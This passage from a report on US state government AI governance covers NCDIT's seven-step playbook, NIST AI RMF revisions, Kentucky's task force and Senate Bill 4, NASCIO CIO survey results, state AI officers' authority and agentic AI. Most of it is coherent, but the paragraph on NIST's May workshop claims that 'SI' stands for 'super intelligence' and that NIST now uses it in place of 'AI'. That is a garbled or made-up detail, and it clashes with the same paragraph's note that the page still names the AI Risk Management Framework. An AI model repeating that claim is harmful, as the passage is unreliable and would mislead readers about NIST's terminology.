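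In September 2026, NCDIT was preparing to launch a statewide playbook with minimum requirements for agencies. NCDIT's *Secure State AI Use* lists seven steps:

1. Identify possible uses of AI.
2. Quantify the risk of each use.
3. Complete a risk profile and a privacy analysis.
4. Obtain the appropriate approval and oversight.
5. Record the use in an inventory and submit it every quarter.
6. Reduce risks through security, privacy and governance controls.
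7. Monitor the system after deployment.

The steps resemble NIST's progression from describing a system to managing it, although the announcement does not credit NIST. They also include several of the Blueprint's items, such as finding uses for AI and keeping an inventory. None of the seven steps covers withdrawing a failing system, but the state's 2024 framework calls for ways to deactivate such systems, in wording close to NIST's. That framework required agencies to update their inventories at least once a year, so quarterly submissions would give the state more current information. NCDIT also publishes a list of high-risk applications.

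### Changes to the framework since 2023

When NASCIO recommended the framework, NIST had not yet adapted it to generative AI. It did so in July 2024 by publishing a profile, a document that applies the framework's four functions to a particular setting or technology. The profile identifies 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confabulation, leaks of personal data, harmful bias and users' excessive reliance on a system, and suggests actions to address them. Most of the actions concern governance, testing before deployment, disclosing incidents and tracing the origin of content. The Blueprint barely covers testing and incidents, so the profile is a useful supplement for states.

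The framework is also changing. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) reported in March that NIST had not published a new version and that the four functions and the evaluation of bias and fairness remained intact. The outcomes most likely to change are probably those on workforce diversity and the environmental impact of AI models. By June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried a notice that version 1.0 was being revised. Under NIST's numbering system, "1.1" would indicate a minor revision. The security company NordLayer expects NIST to update its companion playbook after version 1.1 comes out.

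NIST has started work on related guidance. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. According to KPMG, it has also drafted a profile on AI and cybersecurity for use alongside the AI RMF. That profile could help states with the security assessments in item 6. Guidance on incidents is less settled. NIST held a workshop on it in May with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating its incident response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of "AI" on some pages. Its *Super intelligence* topic page, last modified on September 30, 2026, still called the framework the AI Risk Management Framework.

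A revision to the NIST framework could affect states that have written it into their own rules. North Carolina reprinted the 2023 text but told agencies to consult NIST for the current version. If NIST deletes an outcome, agencies may stop assessing it without the state deciding that they should. The state's own principles, which include non-discrimination and consultation with diverse communities, would still apply.

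## How states used the Blueprint and what they had in place by 2026

By 2026, most states had done several of the things the Blueprint recommends, but few state documents mention it. The best-documented case of the Blueprint reaching lawmakers is in Kentucky. NASCIO's executive director presented its twelve considerations there, and less than nine months later the state passed a law on state agencies' use of AI.

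### Kentucky's task force and Senate Bill 4

The Kentucky legislature's Artificial Intelligence Task Force first met on July 9, 2024. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting of the 2024 Interim* (2024) list two guests, Doug Robinson of NASCIO, who presented the twelve considerations, and Ryan Harkins of Microsoft. NASCIO was one of many advisers to the task force, which held five more meetings that year. The materials on the Kentucky General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* page include presentations from Amazon, Salesforce and the state's health cabinet.

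The legislature had already begun a second inquiry in March 2024, four months before Robinson's talk, when its oversight committee asked staff to study AI in the executive branch. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission published the staff's report, *Executive Branch Use Of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, in October. The staff found 38 AI systems in seven cabinets (Kentucky's main departments), but no statewide AI policy or inventory. Cabinets were able to audit only half of the systems. The staff recommended that the Commonwealth Office of Technology, the state's central technology agency, define AI, write policies for buying and using it, train employees, assess risks and take an inventory every year.

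Those recommendations overlap with several of the Blueprint's items, but the staff took their standards mainly from NIST and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. They also pointed to the health cabinet's AI policy as a model. Their endnotes apparently don't cite the Blueprint itself, but they do cite NASCIO's 2023 survey, a workforce study by NASCIO and McKinsey, and Robinson's talk, which included the twelve considerations. It is unclear whether that list shaped the staff's recommendations.

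Kentucky's technology office was also working on its own AI policy. In August 2024, the state's CIO, Ruth Day, told the task force that she hoped to finish it before Thanksgiving, The Levisa Lazer reported.

The task force finished in November with 11 recommendations. The Kentucky House Majority Caucus reprints them in *Artificial Intelligence Task Force shares findings and recommendations for responsible implementation* (2024). The first was to consider a law setting standards for the state's own use of AI. The law would cover ethical uses, business cases, approvals, disclosure, risks from third parties and the privacy of residents' data. NASCIO's list also includes business cases, ethics and privacy. But most of the other recommendations concern matters outside the Blueprint, such as elections, medical privacy and the state's electricity supply.

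Senator Amanda Mays Bledsoe, who co-chaired the task force, introduced Senate Bill 4 in February 2025 with Senator Brandon Storm, a task force member who also co-chaired the oversight committee. The House passed the bill 86–10 and the Senate approved the final version 33–4, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's legislative record for *Senate Bill 4* (2025). Governor Andy Beshear signed it on March 24, and it took effect the same day.

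The Kentucky General Assembly's *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee*, the part of the law on state agencies, covers most of the same topics as the Blueprint. The technology office must create a governance committee, which keeps a registry of generative and high-risk AI systems and develops a process for approving them. The office must also train employees and send the legislature an annual report that includes its reasons for approving or rejecting applications. Agencies must report possible uses of AI and their benefits and risks.

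In other respects, Kentucky went well beyond NASCIO's advice. Agencies must tell the public when they use AI to make or inform a decision about a person or business. If AI makes decisions about residents, the agency must explain how much humans are involved and offer a way to appeal consequential decisions. Agencies cannot use a high-risk system for consequential decisions without a risk management policy and program. For its standards, the law names ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, and does not mention NASCIO.

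The link between the task force and the law is strong. The Kentucky Senate Republicans' *BLEDSOE LEADS KENTUCKY AI* credits the task force's work with leading to the bill, and Horsley (2025) reported in the Kentucky Lantern that several of the task force's recommendations had become law. The task force had recommended legislation on both government AI and elections, and Senate Bill 4 includes rules for state agencies and a right to sue over synthetic media in election advertising.

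The link between NASCIO's presentation and the task force's recommendations is much weaker. Robinson may have helped legislators organize an unfamiliar subject at their first meeting, but they had other sources for the same ideas. Byte Back AI's *Kentucky Enacts Far-Reaching Bill on State Use of AI* traces concepts in the law to the Colorado AI Act and to laws on government AI in Vermont and Connecticut. A statement from a sponsor, or an early draft that followed the twelve items, would be stronger evidence of NASCIO's influence.

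### Presentations and citations elsewhere

NASCIO was still promoting the Blueprint 14 months after its release. On February 8, 2025, Robinson spoke to a task force of the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves legislators and their staff. One of his slides lists all twelve considerations and credits the Blueprint.

In the same talk, Robinson gave six newer recommendations for generative AI. They included starting with small, low-risk pilots and creating a "risk-based maturity scale" for moving from low-risk to high-risk uses. The Blueprint has no such scale, so by early 2025 NASCIO was filling one of the guide's main gaps.

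Few state documents cite the Blueprint directly. The reading list in North Carolina's 2024 framework does not include it. Washington State's WaTech has explained its own plans by citing a different NASCIO publication, the list of CIO priorities for 2026, on which modernization ranked fourth.

States may have used the guide without citing it, as people often do with short checklists. A CIO could have gone through its twelve items with staff while drafting a roadmap and left no public record. But similarities between a state's approach and the guide aren't evidence that the state used it, because the state could have taken the same ideas from NIST, another state's law or an auditor.

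### Adoption of the considerations

NASCIO's annual surveys give the broadest view of what states have put in place. In *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), 51 state and territory CIOs reported which measures they had implemented for generative AI. The table compares their answers with the 2024 figures Robinson gave for the four most common measures. NASCIO did not link its survey options to the Blueprint, so the item numbers are an interpretation.

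| Measure for generative AI | Closest Blueprint item | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on responsible use, security and ethics | 11 | 67% | 88% |
| Inventory of uses | 3 | 61% | 84% |
| Advisory committees and task forces | 5 | 78% | 82% |
| Enterprise policies and procedures | 2 | 72% | 76% |
| Governance framework | 2 | — | 65% |
| Data governance | 4 | — | 53% |
| Procurement terms and contract provisions | 8 | — | 41% |
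| Disclosure by software providers | 3 and 8 | — | 41% |
| Transparency and accountability | 11 | — | 41% |
| Impact on operations and workforce | 10 | — | 27% |

The shares of respondents with inventories and with rules on responsible use each rose by more than 20 percentage points in a year. The increases for advisory bodies and enterprise policies were small. With about 50 respondents, four points is two states or territories. The share with governance frameworks kept rising and reached 78 percent in the 2026 survey, according to Fox-Sowell.

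States were slower to change their data management and contracts. A central office can write a policy or convene a committee fairly quickly, but improving data requires work from every agency that holds it.

The Blueprint calls for purchasing language on both AI and accessibility, but accessibility terms were far more common. In the 2025 survey, 92 percent of CIOs said their states used contract terms to make vendors meet accessibility standards, more than twice the share with procurement terms for generative AI. A likely reason for the difference is that the US Justice Department had issued a binding rule on accessible websites and apps, which at the time of the survey had a compliance deadline of April 2026. States had no comparable federal deadline for AI clauses.

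The least common measure concerned operations and the workforce. NASCIO did not define it, but it seems close to the Blueprint's advice to assess how AI will affect employees. Training was much more common, with 71 percent of CIOs reporting it, so more states had apparently taught employees to use AI than had studied how it would affect their jobs.

Ninety percent of state CIOs reported pilot projects and 86 percent proofs of concept, but only 25 percent had dedicated funding for generative AI. The share of CIOs who said employees in their offices used generative AI in their daily work rose from 53 to 82 percent in a year. Most uses were internal, such as summarizing legislation, writing code and drafting contracts. Some states had begun to offer public chatbots for licensing, permits and unemployment benefits.

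Four of the considerations have no close match among the survey's ten measures: strategic alignment, privacy and security assessments, infrastructure, and measuring results. Other surveys offer some information on privacy and security. NASCIO's *Privacy Persevering* (2026) reports that 31 states have a chief privacy officer or equivalent, and that many of these officers are central to AI governance. Deloitte's *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026), based on a joint survey with NASCIO, reports that 94 percent of state chief information security officers helped develop security policies for generative AI. But only 26 percent were very or extremely confident that their state's information was protected from cyber threats, down from 48 percent in 2022. Neither survey shows how often agencies assess new AI systems before using them, as the Blueprint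 recommends.

### State AI officers and their authority

Most states have put someone in charge of AI, although the Blueprint does not ask them to. In 2023, fewer than 20 percent of states had a chief AI officer or someone with a similar title. By November 2026, at least 46 states had identified someone to direct their AI work, and 25 had an official with "AI" in the title.

These counts come from NASCIO's survey of state AI officers, as reported by Fox-Sowell. Three-quarters of the respondents were the first to hold their job as currently defined. In most cases, the state CIO had created the position without a law or an executive order. A CIO can create a position quickly this way, but a later CIO could presumably change or abolish it just as quickly.

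Nearly all respondents, 97 percent, said their states had AI policies or guidance, and 83 percent had a process for agencies to submit proposed uses for review. Although 72 percent of the officers had jurisdiction over all executive branch agencies, only 44 percent could set statewide AI policies and standards alone. Another 16 percent shared that power with another entity. Just over half could enforce compliance, so in some states an agency may have to submit its plans to an officer who cannot stop them.

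Fifty-six percent of respondents said their states had no dedicated AI budget, and 75 percent named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges. An office short of money and staff can publish a use policy, but it would struggle with the Blueprint's more demanding items, such as questioning every agency about its inventory or checking how systems perform after launch.

NASCIO concluded that chief AI officers would benefit from full authority to set and enforce standards. This would address the divided authority that has long limited state CIOs. But the evidence for this conclusion comes from officials who would gain power from the change, and agencies might disagree.

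### Limits of the surveys and outside checks

All of these figures rely on officials' descriptions of their own states. California's first inventory showed that official answers can differ greatly from actual use.

The people answering also change, since twelve state CIO positions changed hands in 2024 and nine more in 2025 before NASCIO published that year's survey. A new CIO might judge the same policy more strictly than the last one did, or not know about work in other agencies. The survey of AI officers covers only 33 states and territories, so at least 13 of the 46 states with someone directing AI did not take part. States with an established program may have been more likely to respond, which would make the 97 percent figure too high for the country as a whole.

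NASCIO also writes both the advice and the survey questions. Many of the answer options resemble its recommendations, and CIOs may want to tell their own association that they have followed its advice. The 2025 list has no option for banning a use of AI or withdrawing a system that failed, so the results would not show that a state had done either.

Other organizations' findings broadly agree with NASCIO's. NASTD, an association of state technology directors, found in 2025 that 70 percent of states had an AI inventory, compared with 84 percent in NASCIO's survey. The gap may exist because the directors carry out CIOs' instructions and so see unfinished work more closely, or because the surveys differed in wording or in which states responded. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley counted 43 states with at least some AI governance, which is consistent with NASCIO's high figures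 for policies and committees but doesn't measure how well the governance works.

Code for America found that states had moved quickly on governance and experiments but more slowly on expanding projects. Nearly every state had launched some kind of AI pilot, but states were not systematically measuring impact. This is the best available evidence on the Blueprint's last item, and it suggests that few states can show whether AI has made a service faster or more accurate.

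In NASCIO's research with the consulting firm Accenture, 90 percent of CIOs said generative AI could improve residents' experience of government, but only 6 percent reported mature, large-scale use (*New Report Reveals How GenAI Can Elevate Citizen Experience in State Government*).

AI policies can also go out of date. In December 2026, the Aspen Policy Academy proposed that states use an AI-assisted tool to find gaps in their AI policies, according to StateScoop's *States could use AI to keep their own AI policies up to date* (2026). Kentucky requires its technology office to update its AI policies at least once a year.

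### NASCIO's later guidance on data and agentic AI

NASCIO has expanded on some of the Blueprint's considerations in later publications. In 2024, it studied data management and quality with the consulting firm EY. Government Technology reported that state officials ranked data governance and business intelligence (the analysis of data to inform decisions) highest among areas of data management for the effort their governments gave them. Metadata, which describes a dataset's contents and origin, ranked among the lowest.

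NASCIO advised states to keep a comprehensive inventory of their data and to build data catalogs that show where data came from, whether anyone has changed it and how agencies use it. This advice is more practical than the Blueprint's advice to check data sources for bias, because an agency cannot check a source it has no record of. It also means a state needs two inventories, one of its AI systems and one of the data they use.

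In March 2026, NASCIO published a report on agentic AI, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks by itself. In its 2025 survey, NASCIO had described states as only starting to consider the technology. The Blueprint's advice on inventories, security and training also applies to agents, but NASCIO wrote it when most state employees were using generative AI to draft text. An agent that can change a benefits record or send a notice can do harm before anyone reads its output, so states have to decide which actions an agent may take without a person's approval. The Blueprint does not address this question. Kentucky's law comes closer by requiring human review of what generative and high-risk systems produce, at a level that depends on the use and the risk.
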